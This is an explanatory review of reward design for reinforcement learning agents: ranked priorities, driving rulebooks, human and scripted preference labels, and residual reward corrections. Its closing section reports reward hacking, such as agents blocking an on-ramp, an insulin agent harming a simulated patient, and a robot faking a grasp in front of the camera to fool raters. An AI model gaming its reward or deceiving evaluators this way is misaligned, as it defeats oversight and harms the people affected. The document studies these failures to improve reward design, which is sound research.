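Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and the second was to shrink the tumour. A program compared 1,000 pairs of treatment courses according to these priorities, with some random errors. On 1,000 new comparisons, LORI predicted the answer 92.4% of the time, while a single learned reward did so 89.1% of the time. Treatment policies trained on LORI's rewards beat the simulated clinicians' policy in 71.5% of comparisons. The figure was 65.7% for policies trained on the single reward and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

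The test favoured LORI in two ways. The program that produced the answers used LORI's own model of preferences. The researchers also let LORI's rewards level off above a threshold, as the true first priority does, but restricted the single reward to a weighted sum. Some of the gain may come from the threshold rather than from keeping the criteria separate. The accuracy gap of 3.3 points is not much larger than the 2.7-point variation in LORI's results over five runs. When the program used a weighted sum to produce the answers instead, the two methods were about equally accurate (96.9% and 97.0%), so the extra reward function did no harm.

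The team also applied LORI to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by liver transplant decisions in the United States in 2019. They estimated how long each patient would survive without a transplant (need) and how many days a transplant would add (benefit). The single reward weighted need at 0.0137 and benefit at 0.0086 per day, so a large enough benefit could always outweigh need. LORI's first reward depended almost entirely on need and its second almost entirely on benefit. Each day of need added 0.0139 to the first reward, so its margin of 0.8944 was equivalent to about 64 days.

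Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits American practice, in which hospitals receive offers according to how sick their patients are, and clinicians then decide whether to accept an organ or wait for a better one. The agreement is encouraging because the researchers didn't give LORI the order of priorities. But for the liver data they compared only the trade-offs implied by each model, and didn't report which model predicted decisions better.

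A long list of criteria may not need a reward function for each one. In another simulation with ten true criteria, LORI's errors fell as the researchers added reward functions up to the seventh, then stopped falling. The last few criteria decided so few comparisons that random errors hid their effect.

If people have already chosen the measurements, a program can learn just their ranking. For example, a car buyer might care about body type first, then make, then colour. Moussa and Liu (2019) did this in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* for objects with ten attributes, each with five possible values. Finding the list that agrees with the most comparisons is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But their exact method was practical at this size, even when they reversed 15% of the comparisons. Attributes with a few fixed values tie often, so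 their method needs no margins. Distances and speeds would first have to be sorted into bands.

### Training on separate rewards

Learned rewards ranked by priority are useful for control only if the agent can train on them separately. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early method for this in 1998, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extended it to modern training algorithms. The agent estimates the future total of each reward for every action. It keeps the actions whose estimates for the top-priority reward are close enough to the best, then uses the next reward to narrow them down.

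Suppose a car has these estimates:

| Action | Expected collisions | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.010 | 2 |
| Change lane | 0.012 | 6 |
| Carry on | 0.200 | 9 |

With a collision tolerance of 0.005, braking and changing lane are both acceptable, and changing lane is preferred because it makes more progress. With a tolerance of 0.001, only braking is acceptable. Neither case requires a weight to convert collisions into metres.

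The tolerance applies at every step, though, so small concessions can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual shortfall on the top reward is at most the tolerance divided by 1 minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.005 could add up to half a collision. They also prove that the method finds the exact strict-priority policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions on any reward, and a designer usually can't know that difference in advance.

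The team also adapted methods that adjust the policy directly. These improve the second reward while limiting how far the first may fall. They still combine the rewards in a weighted sum at each update, but they raise the weight on the first reward whenever that reward falls too far. With a fixed weighted sum, the designer has to guess one set of weights for the whole of training.

In tests with a safety cost and a task reward, the results were mixed. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the lexicographic agent that estimates action values was the safest but earned no reward. Random shoves moved the agent off course a tenth of the time, so approaching the goal may have carried risks that a strict priority on safety rules out. The versions that directly adjust the policy earned the most reward there and were about as safe as most of their competitors. At a busy simulated junction, every method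 collided about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A real car that kept driving toward its destination without having learned to avoid collisions would be dangerous.

The theory is also less settled when the top criterion has a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few existing methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which normally links the value of one step to the next, doesn't apply. They add that the agent can fail to reach its goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that the equation does hold in finite problems when the order is strict and has no tolerances.

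*LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that weighted sums need extensive tuning, and that mapping out every trade-off becomes impractical as criteria are added. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks avoiding rule violations first and task reward last, with a separate value estimate for each level. Three levels were enough to stop basic ways of dodging the rules, but the paper uses five when the agent could also reach its goal by a fully compliant route. For repeated one-step choices, *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves a limit on losses that, in the simplest case, grows with the square root of the number of criteria. The limit for a combined score grows with the number itself, so with nine criteria the factor is 9 instead of 3.

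### Constraints as an alternative to priorities

A designer can also set a limit on one quantity and let the agent maximise another. This suits criteria that only have to be good enough. Suppose a robot can reach its target by a 10-metre path that spends 2 metres in a danger zone, or by a safe 14-metre detour. The robot takes the short path if the limit is 2 metres in the zone, and the detour if the limit is 1 metre. If the designer uses a penalty instead of a limit, the robot takes the detour when the penalty for each metre in the zone is greater than the penalty for 2 metres of travel. If safety has strict priority, the robot would take even a 1,000-metre detour.

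When a limit applies to an average, the best policy may have to act at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a safe action earns 1, a risky one earns 3 with a 10% chance of an accident, and the average chance of an accident must not exceed 5%. The best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which earns 2 on average and meets the limit exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that strict priorities avoid both the need for randomness and the dependence on the starting point.

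A limit also requires the designer to know what is achievable. If no policy can keep the accident rate below 5%, the limit doesn't rank the policies that exceed it. Skalse and colleagues recommend strict priorities when someone wants a system to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe that is. If the designer does know an acceptable level, a limit lets the agent work on the second goal without pursuing ever smaller gains in safety.

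### Rulebooks for driving

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of priorities used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule scores a possible outcome by how badly the outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above 45 kilometres per hour multiplied by the highest excess speed. For hitting people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so slowing down before an unavoidable collision would lower the score.

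A rulebook ranks the rules but can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose a car finds an obstacle in its lane and has four options:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
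| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. The rules on staying in lane and keeping a safe distance rank in the middle, in no set order. Every other path is better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c can't be compared, since each breaks a middle rule that the other follows. If an engineer ranks staying in lane above keeping a safe distance, b is better, and if the order is reversed, c is better. Leaving the order open gives engineers some freedom, whereas a weighted sum would always produce an answer, perhaps one that nobody intended.

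Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons can't form a circle. They also prove that engineers can add a new rule at the bottom, rank two previously unranked rules, or merge rules of equal rank without reversing any existing preference. A company could therefore write a basic rulebook once and add local rules for each country below it. Engineers can use weighted sums only when merging rules of equal rank.

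The proof works because rulebooks have no tie margins. Lower rules still matter without margins because rule violations have a minimum of 0. Most sensible paths involve no collision, so they tie at exactly 0 and the next rule determines the choice. Continuous goals such as speed or comfort have no such minimum, so a designer who puts one near the top of the list must again choose a margin or leave lower rules with little effect, as with the Hopper's progress.

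nuTonomy's cars used rulebooks in a planner that compares possible paths before driving. To use a rulebook in place of a reward function, a reinforcement learning agent would need a separate value estimate for each rule, or a method that combines the rules into one number again.

### How to test whether one number is enough

The evidence so far doesn't isolate the effect of combining the criteria. Hüyük and colleagues gave their single reward a simpler form than LORI's, Skalse and colleagues wrote their separate rewards by hand, and Bukharin and colleagues scored their main traffic result with a weighted sum. A direct test would use one set of ranked comparisons to train three agents for the same number of steps, one with a Bradley-Terry reward, one with ordered rewards and tie margins, and one with a weighted sum tuned to fit the comparisons. All the models would need the same measurements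 and equally flexible networks. The researchers would then score each agent on every criterion separately and measure how often it gives up some of the top criterion to gain on a lower one.

They could also count circular preferences in the labels before training. If these are rare, and the single-reward agent handles tiebreakers as well as the other agents do, there is little reason to accept the extra complexity of separate rewards. That complexity is worthwhile if the single-reward agent neglects the tiebreakers or its priorities change with the choice of pairs. Skalse and Abate suggest approaching the same question theoretically, by finding a limit on how much an agent can lose when a single reward approximates a goal that the reward can't express exactly.

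## Whether human judgements follow the written criteria

A written list of priorities affects what an agent learns from raters only if the raters apply it. When a rater and a program disagree about two clips, the rater may have made a mistake, may have noticed something the program doesn't measure, or may have a different view of what good behaviour is. Training the raters helps with mistakes, and a longer list helps with missing criteria, but somebody has to decide between different views of good behaviour.

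Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why human labels often did worse than scripted ones on the Atari games: raters made errors, contractors working on the same run judged inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. An agent's final score doesn't show which of these happened. The third reason has nothing to do with judgement, and neither does the Hopper's irregular progress, which came from one contractor who didn't keep to the usual labelling schedule.

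### Following the guide and going beyond it

Human labels worked better than scripted ones on two of the 2017 tasks, for opposite reasons. On the Ant task, the raters apparently followed their guide and gave priority to standing upright, while the program that produced the scripted labels applied different criteria.

The instructions to raters for the racing game Enduro were to favour passing cars and not getting passed, with no mention of getting closer to the car in front. If nobody overtakes in either clip, a rater following the instructions literally would call a tie, as the scripted teacher did whenever neither clip earned points. The human raters tended to reward progress towards overtaking anyway, so they had either added a criterion or interpreted an existing one broadly.

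Raters can't follow some written criteria. The 2017 team dropped the torque penalty for this reason, but later projects have been less careful. *Preference Transformer* told its raters that the Hopper should move as far as possible "while minimizing energy costs", and later instructions have used the same words. A rater can only guess at effort from how frantic the movement looks, while the standard reward subtracts the squared torques exactly, so the instructions are at fault if the rater and the reward disagree about effort.

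Judging behaviour from video can also add criteria that a reward function wouldn't have. In the 2017 pendulum task, the pendulum sometimes left the screen, so the guide ranked a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen above one that the rater couldn't see. A program that reads the pendulum's angle directly doesn't need this rule.

### What scripted teachers leave out

Because so much research relies on scripted teachers, it matters how well they imitate people. The imperfect teachers in *B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, all start from the correct reward and then alter the answer in a fixed way. Suppose clip A earns 1 point on each of its first five steps and nothing on the next five, while clip B earns nothing at first and 0.8 points on each of its last five steps. The totals are 5 and 4, so a perfect teacher picks A. The imperfect teachers behave as follows:

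- The mistaken teacher picks A nine times out of ten and B otherwise.
- The equal teacher calls a tie if its threshold is larger than the difference of 1.
- The skip teacher discards the pair if both totals fall below a minimum, such as 6.
- The myopic teacher gives earlier steps less weight. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, A's total falls to about 2.4 and B's to about 3.3, so it picks B.

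The mistaken teacher in *B-Pref* is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. People presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, and another teacher in the paper imitates this. But all the teachers judge by the same reward function, so they imitate several kinds of imprecision but not a rater who uses other criteria. None of them could put an upright posture first because a guide said so, or value getting closer to a car when that doesn't raise the score.

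### Human and scripted labels on the same clips

*Preference Transformer* compared the two kinds of label directly. Its raters were the researchers, who knew the tasks and robotics well. They watched pairs of three-second clips and could choose a neutral answer. In one task, a four-legged robot had to reach a point in a maze. Raters were told to give priority to reaching the goal quickly, but to mark a robot down if it was falling or heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal than the other one. If the clips were almost tied, they were to decide by the distance each robot had moved.

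In one published example, a human and a scripted teacher compared two robots, one of which had flipped over but was closer to the goal. The scripted teacher chose the flipped robot because its reward didn't cover flipping over. The human chose the other, as the written instructions required. The researchers report high rates of disagreement between humans and scripted teachers on every task, and warn that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. But if the instructions contain rules that the reward lacks, some disagreement is a sign that the raters are following them.

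The researchers also thought that people give some moments more weight than others. The usual reward model scores each step from the current state and action alone, and every step counts equally. Their model also considers the earlier part of the clip and gives each step a weight. Suppose a robot gets 1 for each of three good steps and −2 for a stumble. With equal weights, the average is 0.25, which is higher than that of a dull clip that gets 0 at every step. If the stumble has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the average is −1.1, and the dull clip scores higher. After training on the human labels, the model gave its largest weights to moments such as a turn towards the goal or a flip.

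In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with about 100 paid workers who had no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker read a description of the task and the rules for judging it, and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The workers made 2,000 comparisons for each robot task.

The table shows how well robots performed after training on scripted or human labels. For most tasks, a robot acting at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot arm figures are success rates.

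| Study | Tasks | Usual model, scripted | Usual model, human | Weighted model, scripted | Weighted model, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Transformer* | Maze | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| *Preference Transformer* | Hopper and Walker | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| *Preference Transformer* | Robot arm | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Maze | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
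| Yuan and colleagues | Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Robot hand | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

The first three rows suggest that people judge in a consistent way that the usual model can't represent. The usual model did worse with human labels than with scripted ones, while the weighted model did about as well with either. If human labels were merely noisier, the weighted model should have done worse with them too.

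The rest of the table weakens this conclusion. The paid workers' labels were slightly worse than scripted ones under both models, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. In *Preference Transformer*, about three quarters of the usual model's loss on the Hopper and Walker tasks came from one set of recordings of a partly trained Hopper. With human labels for that set, the usual model scored 11.6 and the weighted model 84.5. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, 87.1 for the usual model and 22.7 for the weighted one, using the same recordings and training algorithm but more comparisons and longer clips. Scores that vary this much are weak evidence of how the raters judged.

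The scores are also biased against raters who follow their instructions. Raters in both studies were told to mark down a Hopper that lands unsteadily, even if it travels further, but success was measured by the task's own reward, which has no term for a steady landing. A robot that gives up some speed to land steadily would therefore get a better rating but a lower score.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, human labels did slightly worse than scripted ones, but this is even weaker evidence. The study used only ten labelled pairs per task, and a program extended those labels to at least 10,000 more pairs by comparing the videos. The Hopper and Walker labels came from the *Preference Transformer* researchers, whose instructions penalised walking on one leg or slipping. Those extra rules may be why only the Walker did worse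 with human labels, but with so few pairs, the choice of pairs could easily matter as much.

### A ranked list for drivers

Yuan and colleagues also gave their workers ranked lists for simulated driving. On a straight road with three lanes, the list was roughly:

1. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without a collision beats one that fails to.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car wins.
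3. A car that keeps to its target lane throughout beats one that doesn't.
4. If the cars spend about as long in the target lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, the rater may call a tie.

The second rule contains a numerical tie margin, which the 2017 guides lacked, but the list still has a gap. If both cars keep to the target lane and one is 1 metre per second faster, the difference is too small for the second rule and too large for the fourth. Two workers could therefore disagree about that pair while both following the list.

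The researchers trained cars on the workers' labels, on scripted labels generated from a hand-written reward with eight terms, and directly on that reward. The table shows the share of successful trips.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Other cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Left turn at a junction | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
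| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The workers' labels did as well on average as a reward that the researchers had adjusted many times, and much better on the left turn. However, the workers and the scripted teacher applied different criteria. The list for the left turn put finishing and avoiding collisions above speed, while the hand-written reward added all the factors together. The improvement on the left turn could have come from the list, from the workers' judgement, or from both. Applying the list to the same clips with a program would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't try this.

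Workers' labels on the left-turn task were compared with those of experts to measure how well the workers understood it. Workers who read only the description were the least accurate. Adding the five explained examples improved their accuracy, and filtering the labels raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Part of the workers' initial error was therefore misunderstanding, which examples could correct. The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the filter discarded labels from workers who did badly on pairs that the experts had already judged, which removes people who disagree with the experts as well as careless workers.

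Raters can also agree on a criterion that nobody has turned into a formula. Yuan and colleagues had workers compare clips of a Walker robot on five qualities, including how human its movement looked, and trained the robot so that each quality could be set to different levels. Five evaluators then watched three videos without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human-looking one, and four correctly picked the least human-looking. The chance of all five picking the most human-looking video by guessing was 1 in 243.

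### Judging decisions instead of totals

A rater can accept every written criterion and still disagree with a scripted teacher about how to judge a whole clip. The teacher adds up the reward in each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

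regret = best possible total from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from the end)

Suppose a robot receives 100 points for reaching a charger and loses 1 point per step. If it starts ten steps away, it can score at most 90 points. The table compares three clips of three steps each.

| Clip | Steps from charger, start to end | Reward in clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walks towards the charger | 10 to 7 | −3 | 0 |
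| B walks away from it | 10 to 13 | −3 | 6 |
| C steps away, comes back and arrives | 1 to 0 | 97 | 2 |

A teacher that adds up rewards rates clips A and B equally, although A is heading for the charger and B isn't. It rates C much higher, mostly because C started next to the charger. A teacher that judges by regret ranks A first because it made no mistakes, C second because it wasted two steps, and B last. The researchers turn regrets into probabilities with the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so the clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

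Regret could explain several of the disagreements above without any new criteria, because people may apply the stated criterion to the future as well as to the clip. A clip of an Enduro car closing in on a rival has less regret than one of a car falling behind, even if neither overtakes during the clip. A clip of a maze robot walking towards the goal may have less regret than one of a robot that is closer but heading away.

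In a grid-world game, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. When they learned rewards on the assumption that people judge by regret, the resulting behaviour also fitted people's preferences better. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, a regret model can recover a reward equivalent to the true one, while a summed-reward model sometimes can't. In the example, a summed-reward model couldn't learn that the charger is worth reaching from any number of ties between A and B.

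Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour under a reward that the program is still learning. This is manageable in a small grid but much harder for a walking robot. *Preference Transformer* notes that the method depends on several assumptions, but suggests combining regret with its own weighted model.

Another option is to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways to make people's judgements match whichever model the learning program assumes, without changing what those people wanted the agent to achieve. They showed people the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained them to judge by one of the two, or changed the wording of the question. All three had significant effects.

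These results make it harder to treat a rater's answer as a direct measure of what the rater values, because the same person with the same goals can give different answers after a short lesson or a differently worded question. They also suggest a simple remedy, which is to write instructions that explain how to judge a clip as well as what counts as good. Showing people the numbers is less practical because calculating them requires the true reward, which the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

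Ordinary instructions may already push raters towards judging by summed reward or by regret. The 2017 guides told raters to decide only on events they saw in the clip. A strict reading of this favours summed reward, because regret also depends on what could happen afterwards. The Enduro raters seem to have looked ahead anyway.

### Driving rules and a crowd's preferences

In one test, on driving, the written criteria and the human judgements were independent. Chang and colleagues wrote the ranked rules in *ScenicRules* without the preference data from the *Reasonable Crowd* (2021). The rules matched 80.9% of the overall preferences in that dataset, and its median annotator matched about 84%.

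These two figures allow a rough estimate of how well the rules predict one annotator's choices. If annotators depart from the overall preference independently, two typical annotators agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), and the rules agree with a typical annotator on about 71%. So the rules predict one annotator's choice nearly as well as another annotator's choice would.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. These differences explain why no list of criteria can match every individual, but they don't fully explain why the list sometimes fails to match the overall preference. Each pair has only one overall preference, so a good enough list could in principle match the overall preference for every pair. Differences between people matter most where the vote was close and another group might have chosen the other path.

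Other tests narrow down the causes of the disagreement. Adjusting thresholds, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian, raised agreement only to 81.8%, a change smaller than the variation between tests. Giving each scene its own priorities raised it to 86%. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the four groups below the most serious safety rules, so about 14% of the choices don't fit even the best order for their scene. In those cases, a criterion may be missing or badly measured, the wrong rule may have top priority, or the overall preference may be unreliable.

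One missing criterion is responsibility, as in the scene where pedestrians walked up to the car and most people wanted it to hold its course. Moving predictability above clearance produces the right answer there, but Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules would do better to distinguish whether the car or the pedestrian came too close. If they are right, people were using a distinction missing from the list in that scene, rather than ranking its criteria differently.

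Some changes of priority more clearly depend on context. The researchers give the example that an ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. A car with weak brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. A single order of priorities for all cars would get these cases wrong, however carefully the raters judged.

Matching choices also don't show that people chose for the reasons given in the rules. In one test, the researchers changed how the program decides whether another vehicle is in front or to the side. This changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 comparisons but changed the preferred path in only 23. In at least 228 comparisons, therefore, the two versions of the rules gave the same answer for different reasons, and the human choices can't show which reason people had. An agent trained on those choices could learn either reason, and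 the difference would appear only where the two reasons lead to different paths.

### Raters who want different things

Pooling labels works badly when raters want different things. If half the raters prefer the faster of two clips and half prefer the smoother one, a Bradley-Terry model gives both clips the same reward, just as it would if every rater had called a tie or guessed.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, propose keeping raters' judgements separate. In their example of a robot that handles objects, ordinary operators can judge whether it put an object in the right place, but only an expert can assess how stable the grip is or how quickly the parts will wear out. Their method learns a reward model for each rater and trains several policies, each with a different balance between the raters. The people involved can then resolve their disagreement by choosing a policy,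 rather than having the program resolve it.

In four simulated environments, this method came closer than its competitors to a reference agent on both objectives at once. The paper assumes that each teacher gives fixed weights to a few hidden measurements, such as speed, jump height and energy use. To learn the measurements separately, the program asks each question under slightly different weights. A scripted teacher can apply these weights exactly, but a person may not be able to judge one clip with 60% of the weight on speed and the next with 65%.

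Separate models also preserve mistakes. If one rater has misunderstood the instructions, Adikari and colleagues' method would model the misunderstanding as another point of view and train policies to satisfy it. Researchers need to know why raters disagree before deciding whether to correct the raters, combine their labels or keep the labels separate.

### How to find out why raters disagree

No experiment described here had people and a program apply the same written list of criteria to the same clips. Uni-RLHF and *Preference Transformer* gave people a list, but the program used a reward function whose contents differed from that list. The driving study ran a program on a list that the annotators had not used. A better experiment would start with a list precise enough for a program to apply, including how close two clips must be to count as a tie, and give the same list to several raters.

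Each rater would judge some pairs twice, on different days, to measure careless errors. Suppose a rater makes a careless error on a fraction e of pairs. The two answers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

If the rater repeats 82% of the answers, e is 0.1. Now suppose the same rater disagrees with the program on 25% of pairs, and let q be the share of pairs on which the rater's settled opinion differs from the list. Then

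0.25 = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

which gives a q of about 0.19. Careless errors would therefore explain less than half of the disagreement. The same sum puts the drone study in perspective. Its designer disagreed with the hand-written formula on 39.3% of pairs. Even if 10% of the designer's answers were careless errors, the designer's settled opinion would still differ from the formula on about 37% of pairs, because some errors produce agreement by accident.

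Asking a rater the same question twice won't reveal that they misread the instructions, because they will make the same mistake both times. The researchers could show each rater the disputed pairs again, with the list and the program's measurements, and ask for a final answer and a reason. A rater who switches had probably misread the clip or the list. If most raters keep their answers and give the same reason, such as who caused a near miss, the list lacks a criterion. If they understand the list but split into stable groups, they disagree about what the agent should do.

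Two additions would test the remaining explanations. The first is to include pairs with equal reward totals but different regrets, like clips A and B in the charger example, to show whether raters are judging totals or decisions. The second is to give half the raters the same list with the top two criteria swapped. If raters follow the list, the two groups should differ on exactly the pairs where the program's answer changes. If the groups give the same answers, the raters are using their own priorities regardless of the list.

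The main part of the experiment would need only 1,800 comparisons, with five raters each judging 300 pairs and judging 60 of them twice. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, this would take the raters a combined 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

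## How agents exploit each kind of reward, and how comparisons can repair a written one

Agents can exploit faults in both written and learned rewards. The main argument for using the two together is that their faults tend to be in different places.

### Written rewards that omit or misweight a criterion

Much recent work on reward hacking uses a set of simulated tasks from 2022. Each has a plausible written reward and a separate "true" reward for what the designer wanted. In one task, an agent controls several self-driving cars where an on-ramp joins a highway, and the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the agent's cars block the on-ramp so that nobody else can merge, and the highway traffic keeps moving at full speed.

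Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the highway at 30 metres per second and five are stuck on the ramp. The average speed is 24 metres per second. If the five merge and everyone slows to 20, the average falls to 20. Blocking the ramp therefore scores higher on average speed, even though five drivers stay stuck there. The true reward uses average commute time, which includes their wait.

In another task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The written reward prioritises reducing the cost of insulin and hospital visits, while the true reward is a standard measure of health risk. Hospital visits cost money, so the written reward penalises some illness, but not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained agent's individual doses were close to those of an ordinary policy and only slightly more likely to be low, so someone who checked them one at a time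 might have seen nothing wrong. Over time, however, the patient's glucose typically moved far outside the healthy range.

The other two tasks involve a pandemic and a tomato garden. The pandemic reward leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected. In the garden, standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, so the agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

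### Learned rewards that fail on unfamiliar behaviour

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their 2017 method to test what each contributed. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. Rater error can't explain this failure, because a script compared the clips using the true reward.

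Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the same weakness on nine games. Their agents first imitated an expert's play, then trained on a reward model that kept receiving new comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

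One cause was the timing of the rewards. The reward models generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps, or about a minute of play, but less well over 25 steps. Suppose a model gives its reward for collecting a key two steps before the agent reaches it. The agent can then get this reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth in front of the key, but only once if it collects the key. The 2017 team thought that rewarding the run-up to a success might have helped their robots learn, but in these games it may also have let agents exploit the reward.

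When new comparisons kept coming in during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the score. An exploit soon appeared in the clips, the annotator rated it lower, and the reward model changed. But in most of these runs the annotator was a script, which can't mistake an exploit for good play.

New comparisons also failed to fix a problem in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air. The agents never learned to surface, and one scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for an agent that trained on the game's own score at every step. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agents gained more reward from the extra time for shooting enemies than they lost to the penalty. The comparisons also failed to convey how much bringing divers to the surface is worth compared with shooting enemies. A learned reward can therefore give a criterion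 the wrong weight, as a written one can, even though nobody chose that weight.

### Raters who miss the fault or reward the wrong thing

OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its empty gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons of the same videos would probably have made this worse, because the raters would have kept choosing the fake grasp. The team instead added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

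Raters can also teach the wrong behaviour even when they see everything that matters. Ibarz and colleagues repeated their experiment with contractors, once per game. Human comparisons worked about as well as scripted ones in most games and better in BeamRider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent then sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

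In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised dying, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. The raters also favoured clips where an agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it trapped agents in repetitive movements that led nowhere. The raters had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, so when they favoured promising exploration they were probably trying to coach the agent as well as judge it.

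Random mistakes usually did less damage. The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%. When the researchers gave a scripted teacher error rates in this range, performance fell only slightly in most games but much more in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few comparisons are informative and each mistake matters more.

### Why combine the two

A written reward uses the same formula in every state, so the average-speed reward omits waiting time on an empty road as well as in a jam. The omission changes the agent's behaviour only where blocking other cars increases the reward. Once someone notices such a fault, they can often correct it everywhere with a single edit. Noticing it beforehand is harder, as the experts' mistakes in Hungry Thirsty showed.

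A learned reward can be accurate for behaviour that raters have judged and badly wrong for anything else. New comparisons help when the agent does something unfamiliar, a better view helps when raters can't see what happened, and clearer instructions may help when raters reward a step towards the goal instead of the goal itself.

A combined reward could use the written formula where there are no comparisons and use comparisons to correct its faults. The correction may also be simpler to learn than a whole reward. In the tomato garden, the written reward's only fault is that it gives credit for standing at the sprinkler. A model that learns from scratch has to learn that every tomato matters and that each one counts only once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that after 1,800 comparisons, such a model rewarded the agent every time it entered a square with a tomato, and the agent stayed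 at a single tomato.

### Adding a correction to the written reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used a simple combination:

total reward = written reward + learned correction

A neural network computes the correction, and it is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss so that the written reward plus the correction fits the comparisons. The researchers rescale the written reward to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. This keeps the two parts on a similar scale but limits what the correction can repair. If the written reward is 3 in one state and 0 in another, the correction can bring them no closer than 2 and 1, so it can't reverse their order.

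The researchers tested the method mainly with scripted teachers on simulated robots. On two tasks, a robot arm trained on the written reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The written reward also made training less sensitive to wrong answers. In a button-pressing task with 10% of answers wrong, robots that learned from comparisons alone succeeded 16% of the time, while those that also had a hand-written reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% of answers wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%.

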